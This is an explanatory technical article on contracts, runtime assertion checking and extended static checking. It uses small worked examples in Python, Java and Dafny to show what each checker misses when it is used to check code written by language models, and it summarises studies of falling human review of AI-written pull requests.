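# Runtime assertion checking and extended static checking of code written by language models

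## Contracts as a check on code that nobody reads

A contract is a checkable statement of what a piece of code requires and what it guarantees. A function that finds the largest number in a list might require a non-empty list and guarantee that it returns a member of the list that no other member exceeds. A runtime assertion checker compiles the contract into tests and executes them with the program, so it checks only the runs that happen. An extended static checker tries to prove from the program text, without running the program, that the contract holds for every possible input.

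Runtime assertion checkers and extended static checkers are decades older than language models. Models now write a large share of new software, faster than people can read it, but a person might still read a three-line contract without reading the sixty lines of code under it. Whether checking the code against its contract can replace reading the code depends on what the checker can miss and where the contract came from.

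### A function and its contract

Here is the list example in full, in Python with the contract as comments. The notation `a[:i]` means the first `i` elements of `a`.

```
def largest(a):
    # requires   len(a) > 0
    # ensures    result is in a, and x <= result for every x in a
    # changes    nothing
    best = a[0]
    i = 1
    while i < len(a):
        # invariant  1 <= i <= len(a), best is in a[:i],
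        #            and x <= best for every x in a[:i]
        if a[i] > best:
            best = a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return best
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must be true of the inputs when the function starts. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which must be true when the function returns. The loop invariant is a property that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. Here, the invariant is that `best` is the largest of the elements seen so far. When the loop stops, `i` equals the length of the list, so every element has been seen and the invariant implies the postcondition. A static checker needs the invariant because it cannot try every length of list one by one.

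The `changes` line is a frame condition, which lists what a function may change. Without it, a function could satisfy the postcondition by overwriting every element with zero and returning zero.

Bertrand Meyer introduced the term "contract" and built the idea into his programming language Eiffel in the 1980s. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared a function call to hiring a courier in Paris, where the sender must pay a fee and keep the package under five kilograms, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. Dividing the obligations this way determines which side is at fault, so the bug is in the caller if a program calls `largest` on an empty list, and in `largest` if it returns the wrong number for a valid list. Meyer treated a missing precondition or postcondition as the condition "True", which any state of the program satisfies, so leaving out the contract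 is equivalent to writing one that guarantees nothing.

### Two kinds of checker

Eiffel was the model for runtime checking. A compiler option sets how much the program checks as it runs, from nothing, through preconditions only (the default), up to every invariant. *ET: Design by Contract*, part of the language's documentation, recommends the highest level during development and usually little or none in the released version. The Java Modeling Language (JML) brought the approach to Java, with contracts in special comments that an ordinary compiler ignores. According to *An overview of JML tools and applications* (Burdy, Cheon and colleagues, 2004), JML's runtime checker is designed so that every violation it reports is a real violation of the contract as written, even if the tool has to skip clauses it cannot execute. Plain `assert` statements in Python do a simpler version of the same job,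 and C++ added contracts in its 2026 standard.

This kind of static checking began at Digital Equipment Corporation's Systems Research Center with ESC/Modula-3, which *Extended Static Checking* (Detlefs, Leino and colleagues, 1998) describes. The same laboratory, by then part of Compaq, later built ESC/Java, presented in *Extended Static Checking for Java* (Flanagan, Leino and colleagues, 2002). ESC/Java checks for common errors, such as an array index out of bounds, and for breaches of simple contracts. It turns the code and its contract into proof obligations, which are logical formulas that must hold for every input for the code to satisfy the contract. It passes these to an automatic theorem prover and warns the programmer when a proof fails. Such tools are modular, meaning that they check each function separately, using only the contracts of the functions it calls. A later version, ESC/Java2,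 accepted more of JML, and OpenJML is its current successor.

ESC/Java's designers deliberately allowed it to miss some errors. Burdy and colleagues give the example of a program that crashes only if four of its large integers satisfy the equation in Fermat's Last Theorem. Ruling out that crash might take a great many annotations, and the designers thought it better to ignore some possible errors like this than to make every user write the annotations. For the same reason, ESC/Java2 by default checks only one pass through a loop, so the programmer doesn't have to write an invariant.

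Today's deductive verifiers make the opposite trade-off. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus verifies programs in Rust, and SPARK verifies programs in a subset of Ada. They can prove that a function meets a full description of what it does, but they require loop invariants and often further hints. Most of them send their proof obligations to an SMT solver, an automatic prover that handles logic mixed with things like arithmetic and arrays. The term "static checker" covers both these verifiers and push-button tools like ESC/Java, but "verified" in Dafny is a much stronger claim than "no warnings" in ESC/Java.

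The old obstacle was the labour of writing annotations. In *Extended Static Checking: a Ten-Year Perspective*, Leino, who worked on both of the early ESC tools, listed among the research challenges whether programs could be annotated without onerous work. A language model can write the annotations, which removes much of the labour but leaves open whether they are any good.

### How much of the code people read

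The best single measurement comes from a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, counted in merged pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

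The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with at least one such comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment held at about half. The share of changes that the firm later reverted did not rise. That counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but the firm could revert a faulty change only if somebody noticed the fault, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out hidden problems. The firm was also unusually AI-friendly and had unlimited tool budgets, so its numbers may not be typical.

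*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in public GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16%. Much of this low rate seems to be due to which projects use agents, because in repositories that also held human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. However, about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work.

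Code with a human author may not get a second reader either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI help drew no review or comment from anyone else, while changes by AI alone usually drew some. A human name on the change may reassure people.

AI companies may have moved furthest toward code that nobody reads. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In the open-source AI projects the paper studied, AI-assisted changes by mid-2026 received 36% as many reviewer comments per thousand lines as changes had in early 2024, and other changes received 46% as many.

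None of these studies directly measures whether developers read the code, and a developer who leaves no comments may still have studied it carefully. In a survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar (2026), a company that sells code-checking tools and has an interest in the answer, 48% said they always verify AI code before committing it. Still, these figures make it hard to assume that a person has read any given piece of model-written code line by line.

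*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) concludes that where people skip review, formal contracts become the only scalable way to check that code does what its user meant. This may be too strong, since automated review and ordinary testing also scale. The bigger problem is that somebody still has to know that the contract is right.

### Four things that can be wrong

When a program passes a checker but behaves incorrectly, the fault can lie in the code, the contract, the checker, or the checker's assumptions.

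Suppose a model writes `largest` with one slip, comparing `a[i]` with `a[i-1]` instead of with `best`. For the list 5, 1, 3 the function returns 3. A runtime checker catches the slip when the function runs on that list. But if every test list steadily increases or steadily decreases, the answers are correct and the checker reports nothing. A static checker that examines only one pass through the loop also reports nothing, because it covers only lists of one or two elements, where the slip is harmless. A real fault that a checker fails to report, as in these two cases, is a missed fault. A verifier that requires the loop invariant to hold finds the slip, because the faulty line breaks the invariant. To measure what a checker detects, researchers plant faults like this one in mutants, which are copies of a program or contract with one small, deliberate change.

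A contract is valid if every correct behaviour satisfies it. If the postcondition of `largest` required a result strictly greater than every other element, it would be invalid, since the list 3, 3 has no such member. The checker would then raise a false alarm, reporting an error in code that does what was intended. A static checker can also raise a false alarm when the contract is valid, because its prover failed to find a proof. A contract is strong if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Without the clause "result is in `a`", the contract would be weak, because a function that returns some number larger than anything in the list would pass. A contract that rejects nothing is vacuous.

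Weak contracts do the most damage in static checking. When a runtime checker reports no violations, this shows only that the contracts held on the runs it checked. A static checker's "verified" covers all inputs, and a person is likely to stop checking once they see it. A program that does not do what was asked can then be wrongly accepted, even though every step of the proof may be correct.

The checker is itself a program, so it can have bugs as well as shortcuts like the single pass through a loop. Finally, a proof relies on trusted assumptions that it does not check, such as the stated behaviour of a library. Assumptions about arithmetic are common. A proof of `largest` might assume that if one number is not greater than another, it is less than or equal to it. This is true in mathematics, but computers have a special value called "not a number" for which every such comparison is false.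 If a list begins with this value, `largest` returns it, and the proof would still be accepted even though the result violates the postcondition. A runtime checker can catch this error because it tests the postcondition with the machine's own arithmetic.

### Who wrote the contract

Contracts for model-written code come from a person, from a model working from the request, or from a model that has seen the code. The checker processes all three the same way, but they give very different grounds for trust.

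In Lahiri's running example, a user asks for a function to "remove duplicates" from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that repeats. The user might want the second result while the model writes code for the first.

If the user has written a contract saying that only numbers occurring once may appear in the result, either kind of checker can expose the mistake. The contract comes from the only person who knows what the code is meant to do. But people, including experts, get contracts wrong. When Burdy and colleagues tested Java code against hand-written JML contracts, about half the test failures came from errors in the contracts.

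If a model writes the contract from the request alone, it may well misinterpret an ambiguous phrase in the same way as the model that wrote the code, particularly if they are the same model. Agreement between the contract and the code is then weak evidence that either is right. Checking the code against the contract can still expose slips, because the code may also fail to implement the mistaken interpretation.

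A model that writes the contract after seeing the code may just describe the code. Given a function that keeps one copy of each number, it may write "the result contains each number exactly once", and the verifier proves it. If the user wanted something else, they receive a verified program that does the wrong thing. Such a contract is still useful, for instance for detecting later edits that change the behaviour, but it doesn't independently check whether the user wanted that behaviour.

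### Words that change meaning between papers

Research on this subject comes from several fields that use the same terms with different meanings, especially "sound" and "complete". Burdy and colleagues call ESC/Java "neither sound nor complete", meaning that it misses some errors and that some of its warnings are mistaken. Lahiri applies the same words to contracts, where "sound" means roughly what Burdy and colleagues mean by "complete", and vice versa.

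| Word | Applied to a checker | Applied to a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | it misses no faults of the kind it looks for | it rejects no correct behaviour (valid) |
| Complete | it raises no false alarms | it rejects incorrect behaviour (strong) |

An unsound checker thus accepts bad code, and an unsound contract rejects good code. The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. For people who build bug finders, a positive is a warning, so a false positive is a false alarm. In an experiment that counts "verified" as the positive outcome, a false positive is bad code that was accepted, which is nearly the opposite error and much more dangerous.

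## How each checker works, shown on four small functions

A runtime checker turns a contract into code, and a static checker turns it into a logical formula. This difference explains most cases in which one tool finds a fault that the other misses.

### From contract to code

A runtime checker inserts extra code into the program. As Kosmatov, Marché and colleagues (2016) explain in *Static versus Dynamic Verification in Why3, Frama-C and SPARK 2014*, the inserted code throws an exception if a clause of the contract turns out to be false during a run. For `largest`, the function that returns the largest element of a list, the result looks roughly like this:

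```
def largest(a):
    assert len(a) > 0                # requires
    old_a = list(a)                  # a copy, for "changes nothing"
    best = a[0]
    i = 1
    check_invariant(a, i, best)
    while i < len(a):
        if a[i] > best:
            best = a[i]
        i = i + 1
        check_invariant(a, i, best)
    result = best
    assert result in a               # ensures
    for x in a:                      # ensures, "for every x in a"
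        assert x <= result
    assert a == old_a                # changes nothing
    return result

def check_invariant(a, i, best):
    assert 1 <= i <= len(a)
    assert best in a[:i]
    for x in a[:i]:
        assert x <= best
```

The precondition becomes a test on entry, and the postcondition becomes a test just before the function returns. The loop invariant needs one test before the loop and another at the end of every pass. "For every x in a" becomes a loop, which works because the list is finite. A condition on every pair of elements, such as that a list is sorted, becomes one loop inside another. No loop can finish checking a condition on every integer, so E-ACSL, a runtime checker for C, does not support such conditions.

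Some clauses compare the state after the call with the state before it, so the inserted code has to save the earlier value on entry. For the frame condition of `largest`, it copies the whole list. In Python, `old_a = a` would only give the same list a second name, so the comparison at the end would succeed even if the function had changed the list. If a postcondition refers only to a number, such as the size of a collection before the call, the code can store just that number. OpenJML, which includes both a runtime and a static checker for Java, instead checks frame conditions by testing each assignment as it happens against the list of things the function may change.

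Tools also differ in what they do about a violation. A program instrumented by E-ACSL aborts when it violates an assertion, according to *Static and Dynamic Verification of Relational Properties on Self-Composed C Code* (2018). OpenJML by default prints a message and lets the program continue, so one run can report several violations. The program then ends with the same exit code as it would without the checks, unless the user sets a different one, according to the OpenJML user guide, *Does your software do what it should?* (Cok, 2022). A script that reads only exit codes would therefore record a run with violations as a success. Users can instead have OpenJML throw an exception at the first violation.

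The inserted checks follow Meyer's division of blame between caller and function. OpenJML checks a function's precondition in the caller, just before the call, and its postcondition at the end of the function. If the precondition fails, the postcondition need not hold, so OpenJML skips it. Automatically generated tests may themselves break a precondition. OpenJML has an option that separates these failures from precondition failures deeper in the program, which are real bugs.

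### From contract to formula

A static checker never runs the function. It starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the code, computing for each statement what must be true just before it. For a function with precondition P, body b and postcondition Q, Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, write the proof obligation as

P ⟹ (b wp Q)

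where "b wp Q" is the weakest precondition of b for Q. This is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that b will finish with Q true. The obligation is therefore that whenever the precondition holds, the body will deliver the postcondition. Edsger Dijkstra devised this calculus in the 1970s, and it needs only a few rules:

| Statement | What must hold before it, so that Q holds after it |
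|---|---|
| `x = e` | Q, with `e` written in place of `x` |
| `S` then `T` | the condition for `S`, with the condition for `T` as its goal |
| `if B: S else: T` | where B is true, the condition for `S`; where B is false, the condition for `T` |
| `y = f(e)` | the precondition of `f` holds for `e`, and Q holds for every value of `y` that the postcondition of `f` allows |
| `while B: S`, with invariant I | I holds now; whenever I and B hold, running `S` makes I true again; whenever I holds and B is false, Q holds |

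The assignment rule works backwards from the goal, the condition that must hold after the statement. To find what must hold before the statement `i = i + 1`, replace `i` in the goal with `i + 1`. If the goal is `i <= len(a)`, then `i + 1 <= len(a)` must hold beforehand.

After a call, anything the frame condition lets the function change may have any new value the postcondition permits. Likewise, the second and third parts of the loop rule must hold for all values of the variables the loop changes.

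With an invariant, one proof covers every number of passes, as course notes from the University of Washington explain. The loop rule gives a sufficient condition, but it may not be the weakest one because it depends on the supplied invariant. If the invariant is poor, the proof of a correct loop fails. The checker also needs a way to prove that the loop ends, usually a whole number that decreases on every pass and cannot go below zero. In `largest` this is `len(a) - i`. The OpenJML tutorial adds a frame condition for the loop, which the tool tries to infer if the programmer leaves it out.

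Here is the central step of the proof for `largest`, which shows that a pass through the loop preserves the invariant. Take the clause "x <= best for every x in a[:i]" as the goal at the end of the pass. Going back through `i = i + 1` turns it into "x <= best for every x in a[:i+1]", which now includes the element `a[i]`. Going back through the `if` gives two cases:

- If `a[i] > best`, then every x in a[:i+1] must be at most `a[i]`. This is true, because the earlier elements are at most `best`, and `best` is less than `a[i]`.
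- If `a[i] <= best`, then every x in a[:i+1] must be at most `best`. This is true of the earlier elements by the invariant, and of `a[i]` by the case itself.

The rest of the proof is easier. Before the loop, `a[:1]` contains only `a[0]`, which is also `best`, so the invariant holds. After the loop, the invariant implies the postcondition, as described above. A static checker also generates obligations that nobody wrote down, such as that every list index is within range. Proving this for `a[0]` requires the precondition of `largest`, because an empty list has no `a[0]`.

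This step fails for the faulty version of `largest` that compares `a[i]` with `a[i-1]`. The first case becomes "if `a[i] > a[i-1]`, then every x in a[:i+1] must be at most `a[i]`", and the invariant no longer implies it. The list 5, 1, 3 with `i = 2` and `best = 5` is a counterexample. It satisfies the invariant, and 3 is greater than 1, but 5 is greater than 3.

### How the solver searches

An SMT solver finds such cases by searching for values that make the obligation false, meaning they satisfy P but not "b wp Q". If it shows that none exist, the obligation holds for every input and the proof succeeds. If it finds some, they form a counterexample. It may also run out of time or memory before reaching either result.

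The raw output of a solver is often hard to use. Huang and colleagues describe a faulty maximum function in Eiffel whose loop stops one element too early. The prover's only message was that a postcondition "may be violated". The solver's counterexample was an array of 11,800 elements, with a 0 in the second-to-last place and a 5 in the last. Their tool, Proof2Test, reruns the solver for smaller values until it gets a two-element array containing 0 and 1. It then writes an ordinary test that fails when run. On 20 Eiffel programs this took less than half a second on average.

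Proof2Test thus uses the static checker's warning to generate a test for the runtime checker. If the test fails, the fault is real. In a small proportion of cases the test passed, usually because the code did what its author intended but the contract was incomplete.

### What a caller cannot see

The call rule makes checking modular because a function's body never appears in its caller's proof. According to the OpenJML tutorial, the checker can verify caller and callee independently as long as the contract between them stays the same. A programmer can therefore rewrite a function's body and recheck only that function. The rule also works for recursive functions. The proof assumes the contract at the inner call while proving it for the outer one, and this circularity is harmless if the program also provably terminates.

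The drawback is that the caller's proof cannot use any fact about the body that the contract leaves out. Cok gives the example of an absolute value function, `abs`, whose contract guarantees only that the result is not negative. A caller passes it a non-negative number `i`, stores the result in `j`, and asserts that `i` and `j` are equal. The body of `abs` makes this assertion true, but OpenJML reported that it could not prove it and gave the counterexample `i = 1`, `j = 2`, which the contract allows.

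So a proof about a caller can go wrong if the callee's contract guarantees too little or guarantees something false. The four functions below include examples of both.

| Function | Is the code right? | Runtime checker | Static checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint in a binary search | no | silent in ordinary tests | reports the fault |
| Sorting with a bag | yes | silent | false alarm |
| Caller of a faulty library | no | reports the first bad input | accepts it |
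| Maximum that returns 0 | no | silent on every input | accepts it |

### Binary search and the number that wraps around

Binary search looks for a value in a sorted array by checking the middle element and then discarding the half that cannot contain the value. It keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, and repeatedly computes the one in the middle. Here is that computation as a separate Java function, with a contract in JML:

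```
//@ requires 0 <= low && low <= high;
//@ ensures  low <= \result && \result <= high;
static int middle(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

The assignment rule gives the proof obligation directly:

0 ≤ low ≤ high ⟹ low ≤ (low + high)/2 ≤ high

This is true for mathematical integers, since the average of two numbers lies between them. But a Java `int` has 32 bits and a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. A sum above that wraps around to a negative number. If `low` and `high` are both 1,073,741,824, their sum is one more than the maximum and becomes -2,147,483,648. Half of that is -1,073,741,824, which is not a valid array index.

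Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes this bug in the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library. It had been there for about nine years when it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* had the same bug in a version that Bentley had proved correct and tested. Bentley's proof took the midpoint to be the average of the two positions, rounded down, as it would be if integers had no upper limit.

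A runtime checker can detect the overflow only in a run where it occurs. The sum overflows during a search only if the array has at least 1,073,741,825 elements, which take up more than four gigabytes, and the search ends up near the top. On a test array of a thousand elements, the inserted check passes every time. When the sum does overflow, the check fails, but Java would have stopped the program anyway because of the negative index.

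However, the result depends on which function the tester calls. About half of the pairs that the precondition of `middle` allows will overflow, so a few random calls to `middle` alone would very probably expose the fault. Tests that run a whole search rarely trigger it. This difference is a reason to put contracts on small functions even if nobody intends to prove anything.

A static checker doesn't need an enormous array, because the solver can pick any values that satisfy the precondition. Erkok's *Documentation SBV Examples BitPrecise BrokenSearch* uses a Haskell library that calls an SMT solver, which returned 1,073,741,824 for `low` and 1,073,742,336 for `high`. A newer version of the example on Hackage, the Haskell package repository, shows a different pair. Many pairs cause a violation, and the solver can return any of them.

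The solver finds the overflow in `(lo+hi)/2` only if the checker models the machine's arithmetic. The OpenJML tutorial describes three ways to treat integers: as Java integers that wrap around silently, as Java integers with an error reported if overflow is possible, and as unlimited mathematical integers. By default, OpenJML applies the second to code and the third to contracts, so it reports an error for this expression.

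Using Java's wrap-around arithmetic for both the code and its contract can hide faults. If a function computes `i + 1` and its contract promises a result equal to `i + 1`, both sides wrap around on overflow and the proof succeeds. A runtime checker has the same weakness if it evaluates contracts in the program's arithmetic. E-ACSL avoids this by compiling contract arithmetic to calls to a library for integers of any size wherever a machine integer might be too small.

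Overflow checking is optional in Gobra, a static checker for Go. In the binary search example in Gobra's *Overflow Checking*, the tool reports the overflow once the user adds a line that turns the check on. "Verified" may therefore mean different things for the same function, depending on this setting.

The fix is to write `low + (high - low) / 2`. Since `low` is at least zero, `high - low` is between zero and `high`. Adding half of it to `low` gives at most `high`, so nothing overflows and the obligation holds. A programmer who is sure that no array will have a billion elements could instead add `high < 1073741824` to the precondition. The checker would then accept the original code, but every call would need a proof that it respects the limit.

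### A correct sorting function that a static checker rejects

Wilson, Maharaj and Clark, in *Flexible and Configurable Verification Policies with Omnibus*, built a Java-like language called Omnibus whose tools include both kinds of checker. One of their examples sorts a list of integers by putting them all in a `Bag` and taking out the smallest one until the bag is empty. In Python notation it looks like this:

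```
def sort(ints):
    # ensures  len(result) == len(ints)
    b = Bag(ints)
    out = []
    while b.size() > 0:
        out.append(b.extract_min())
    return out
```

The code is correct, and the list it returns always has the same length as the input. But the static checker could not verify the postcondition at the `return` statement.

The cause is the contract of `Bag`, which was written in the usual way, in response to the checker's warnings. Wilson and colleagues first ran the static checker on `Bag` with no annotations. It gave five warnings, for instance that an array index might be out of range. To remove them, they added the annotations the checker needed, stating that the size never exceeds the length of the internal array, that the positions in use are not empty, and that nobody may call `extract_min` on an empty bag.

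None of the additions specifies how many elements a new bag contains, or what `extract_min` does to that number. The body of `Bag` settles both questions, but modular checking keeps the body out of the proof about `sort`. As far as the contract goes, `Bag(ints)` might create an empty bag from a list of three numbers. The loop would then never run, and `sort` would return an empty list. Wilson and colleagues cured the false alarm by adding two clauses to `Bag`:

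```
Bag(input)       ensures   size() == len(input)
extract_min()    requires  size() > 0
                 ensures   size() == old size() - 1
```

With these clauses the Omnibus tool accepted `sort`. The proof rests on the fact that the elements in `out` and those still in the bag always add up to the length of the input. For a deductive verifier such as Dafny, the programmer would also have to write this down as a loop invariant:

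`b.size() >= 0 and len(out) + b.size() == len(ints)`

The first new clause makes it true at the start. Each pass adds one element to `out` and, by the second new clause, removes one from the bag, so the total stays the same. At the end the bag's size is neither positive nor negative, so the bag is empty and `out` has as many elements as `ints`.

The runtime checker gives no such warning. It executes the real `Bag`, whose size drops by one with each call to `extract_min` whether or not any contract states this, so the lengths match on every input a tester tries. To translate the second clause, the checker would store the size on entry to `extract_min` and compare it with the size on exit.

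Adding clauses to `Bag` is safe because the static checker then has to prove them against the body of `Bag`. Writing `assume len(out) == len(ints)` just before the `return` is a quicker way to remove the warning, but the checker accepts this without proof, so the warning would disappear even if `sort` were wrong. Wilson and colleagues suggest having the runtime checker test such assumptions during ordinary testing, as the C# tool Spec# does. This gives the assumption some support, but only for the inputs tested.

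The new clauses are enough to prove this postcondition, but not much more. The postcondition only requires the result to have the same length as the input, so a function that returned its input unsorted would satisfy it too. Proving that the result is in order would require a clause in `Bag` stating that `extract_min` returns the smallest element, and proving that the result contains the same numbers as the input would require one stating which elements remain after the call.

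A programmer who doesn't have the source code for `Bag` can still attach clauses to it from outside. These clauses are guesses about how `Bag` behaves, and Wilson and colleagues point out that there is no way to check whether they are right without the source.

### A library that breaks its contract

Suppose that a library provides a function `abs` in compiled form, with a contract but without source code. A program uses it to distribute items over ten numbered buckets:

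```
//@ ensures \result >= 0;
static int abs(int i);          // in the library

//@ ensures 0 <= \result && \result <= 9;
static int bucket(int code) {
    return abs(code) % 10;
}
```

The call rule requires the postcondition of `bucket` to hold for every value that the contract of `abs` allows. These are the numbers from zero upwards, and dividing any of them by ten leaves a remainder between 0 and 9. The proof succeeds, and each step in it is correct.

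But the contract of `abs` is false for one input. The smallest Java `int` is -2,147,483,648 and the largest is 2,147,483,647, so the smallest has no positive counterpart, and negating it gives the same number back. If the library computes `abs` in the ordinary way, `abs(-2147483648)` is negative, and `bucket` returns -8. Cok's version of `abs` rules out this input with a precondition. If the library's contract had the same precondition, the static checker would have reported that `bucket` might violate it.

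The runtime checker catches the fault the first time `bucket` receives this number, because -8 fails its postcondition. To identify the library as the source, the caller also has to test the postcondition of `abs` when the call returns, because the compiler adds checks only to the code it compiles and the library has none. OpenJML can do this, though Cok's guide describes the option as on by default in one place and off by default in another. With the option off, the message would name `bucket`, and somebody would have to trace the fault back to the library.

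The first bad input may not arrive for a long time, because only one of the 4,294,967,296 possible values of `code` fails. A test suite of random numbers will almost certainly miss it unless the tester also includes the extreme values. If the program runs in production with its checks off, the function returns -8 to code that expects a valid bucket number.

According to Cok, users of a library generally have to trust its contracts because they lack the source code needed to verify them. The proof about `bucket` therefore shows only that `bucket` is correct if `abs` is, a condition that a message such as "verified" omits.

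A contract that contradicts itself does more damage. In another of Cok's examples, a method's contract requires it to change nothing and also to increase a counter by one. No outcome satisfies both requirements. The call rule requires Q to hold only for outcomes that the contract allows, so any Q passes, and OpenJML reports no errors in the code after such a call. Its separate check for points the program can never reach does expose the contradiction, but that check is off by default because it can be slow and its results can mislead.

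Errors can also arise when unverified code calls a verified function. The proof of `largest` holds only for non-empty lists, but an unverified caller can still pass an empty one. The program may then fail inside `largest`, so the fault appears to be there rather than in the caller. Wilson and colleagues recommend keeping runtime checks on the preconditions of verified code unless it is clear that no unverified or only runtime-checked code will ever call it directly.

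### A maximum that is always zero

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give a small example in Dafny for the task of returning the maximum of a list. In Python notation it amounts to this:

```
def maximum(nums):
    # ensures  result >= 0
    return 0
```

On the list 5, 3, 7 the function returns 0. The static checker substitutes 0 for `result` in the postcondition to get the proof obligation `0 >= 0`. This is true for any list, so the solver has nothing to search for. The runtime checker evaluates the same comparison while the function runs and also finds it true. More test inputs or a better solver would not change either result.

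In the original, the postcondition refers to a separately defined predicate, `MaxCorrect`, whose definition includes the condition that the result is not negative. On its own, the contract appears to guarantee that the result is the correct maximum. A reader would have to look up the definition of `MaxCorrect` to notice the problem.

If the list may contain negative numbers, the contract is also invalid. The maximum of -2 and -1 is -1, which is less than zero. A correct function would fail the runtime check on that list, and the static checker would not verify it. Someone who relied only on the checkers' messages would reject the correct function and keep the one that always returns zero.

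If the postcondition of `largest` replaced this one, both tools would reject the function. On the list 5, 3, 7, the runtime checker would find that the function's result, 0, is not in the list. The static checker could use any list without a 0 as a counterexample. The weakness is entirely in the contract, and one can test the contract without looking at the code by giving it answers known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, the condition `result >= 0` accepts the right answer, 7, but it also accepts 0, 5 and 1,000. Vempaty and colleagues describe Post2Exe, which automates this kind of check by compiling a postcondition into executable code and running it on correct and incorrect outputs. It can catch a weak contract only if the incorrect outputs include one that the contract accepts.

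## What theory says each checker must miss

A stronger contract would have exposed the `maximum` function that always returns 0. But even with a strong contract, each kind of checker must miss some faults, and which ones it misses depends on what it means when the tool reports no errors.

Let P be a function's precondition, Q its postcondition, and T the set of inputs on which somebody has run it. If a runtime checker has reported nothing, then:

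for every x in T: if P held for x and the function returned, the executable part of Q was true

If a deductive verifier such as Dafny reports that the function is verified, then:

if A is true, then for every x: if P holds for x, the function returns and Q is true

A stands for the trusted assumptions, including that the verifier is sound. The runtime guarantee needs far fewer of these, because the checks run with the real compiler, libraries and machine arithmetic. Neither guarantee establishes that the code does what the user wanted.

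### What a silent run is worth

T is nearly always a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and running all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Testing can still give statistical evidence. Suppose a fault affects a fraction f of the inputs that arise in use, and the tester draws n inputs at random from the same source. All n tests miss the fault with probability (1 − f)^n, or roughly e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is about 3. So 10,000 runs without a failure are good evidence that no more than about 3 inputs in 10,000 fail. They are very poor evidence that the library's `abs` function is correct, because even a million random tests would have only about one chance in 4,300 of hitting its single bad input. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones, which is false when an attacker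 chooses the inputs.

If the checks stay on in the released program, T includes every input the program ever receives. If the program also aborts at the first violation, no function in it can return a result that breaks an executable clause. The abort may still come at a bad moment, and the program may already have sent a payment or deleted a file.

### Why a static checker cannot be perfect

An ideal static checker would always finish, never miss a fault and never raise a false alarm. Here is why nobody can build one. Take any program `p` that never crashes, and add one line after it:

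```
p()
x = 1 / 0
```

The division by zero happens if and only if `p` finishes, so the ideal checker could determine whether any such `p` finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. The same argument applies to an array index out of bounds or a broken postcondition.

Every static checker must therefore miss some contract violations or fail to prove some correct programs. Dafny and SPARK aim never to accept a program that breaks its contract, so they fail to prove some correct ones. ESC/Java does both. Flanagan and colleagues defended this on engineering grounds, since code review and testing are imperfect too. They also noted that programs like those used in undecidability proofs rarely occur in practice, so a checker can be useful if it handles enough of the simple cases.

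The vocabulary can obscure this trade-off. In *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, part of the manual for SPARK's static checker, AdaCore calls GNATprove "sound and complete" and warns in the same sentence that it may issue false alarms. A checker that is complete in the usual sense does not issue false alarms.

A prover may fail to find a proof again even though one exists. The Dafny manual calls a proof "brittle" if a small, valid edit to the program can make the prover time out or report a possible error. The solver uses heuristics and some randomness in its search, so Dafny has a command that repeats each proof with different random seeds and measures how much the solver's effort varies. A brittle proof is still valid, and its later failure does not necessarily mean that the code has become wrong.

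### What the early tools chose to miss

ESC/Java's best-known compromise is to analyse only one pass through each loop body. It analyses the loop test, the body once, and the test again, and replaces any further passes with code that ends execution without an error. It therefore misses faults that occur only in later passes, as well as faults after the loop that appear only if the loop ran twice or more.

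Flanagan and colleagues tried more loop unrolling on ESC/Java's own front end. With two passes, the check took 20% longer and produced only one new warning that looked interesting. With five, it took twice as long and produced no further genuine warnings. That supports the default for the faults ESC/Java checked for in that program, such as null references, but gives little support for using it on a sorting function, whose typical faults appear only with several elements.

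ESC/Java's designers also left out arithmetic overflow because checking for it produced many spurious warnings. They wrote that a program may still have bugs when ESC/Java gives no warnings.

*Soundness and Completeness Warnings in ESC/Java2* (Kiniry, Morkan and Denby, 2006) listed the ways the tool could miss a fault. Some came from its model of Java, which ignored, for example, that a program can run out of memory. Others arose because the tool assumed things it had not proved. When checking a method, it assumed that every existing object satisfied its invariant, a property meant to hold between calls, but at each call it checked the invariants of only the arguments and certain shared fields.

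ESC/Java2 had a similar gap with frame conditions. It relied on a method's frame condition when checking the method's callers but, according to Kiniry and colleagues, did not check that the method itself satisfied the condition. Burdy and colleagues had reported two years earlier that the tool checked most aspects of frame conditions, but by either account users could not safely rely on the check.

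If the prover ran out of time before finding a possible counterexample, ESC/Java2 issued no warning for that method, so users could not tell a timeout from a successful proof. Kiniry and colleagues responded by adding warnings wherever the tool's reasoning might be unsound or incomplete.

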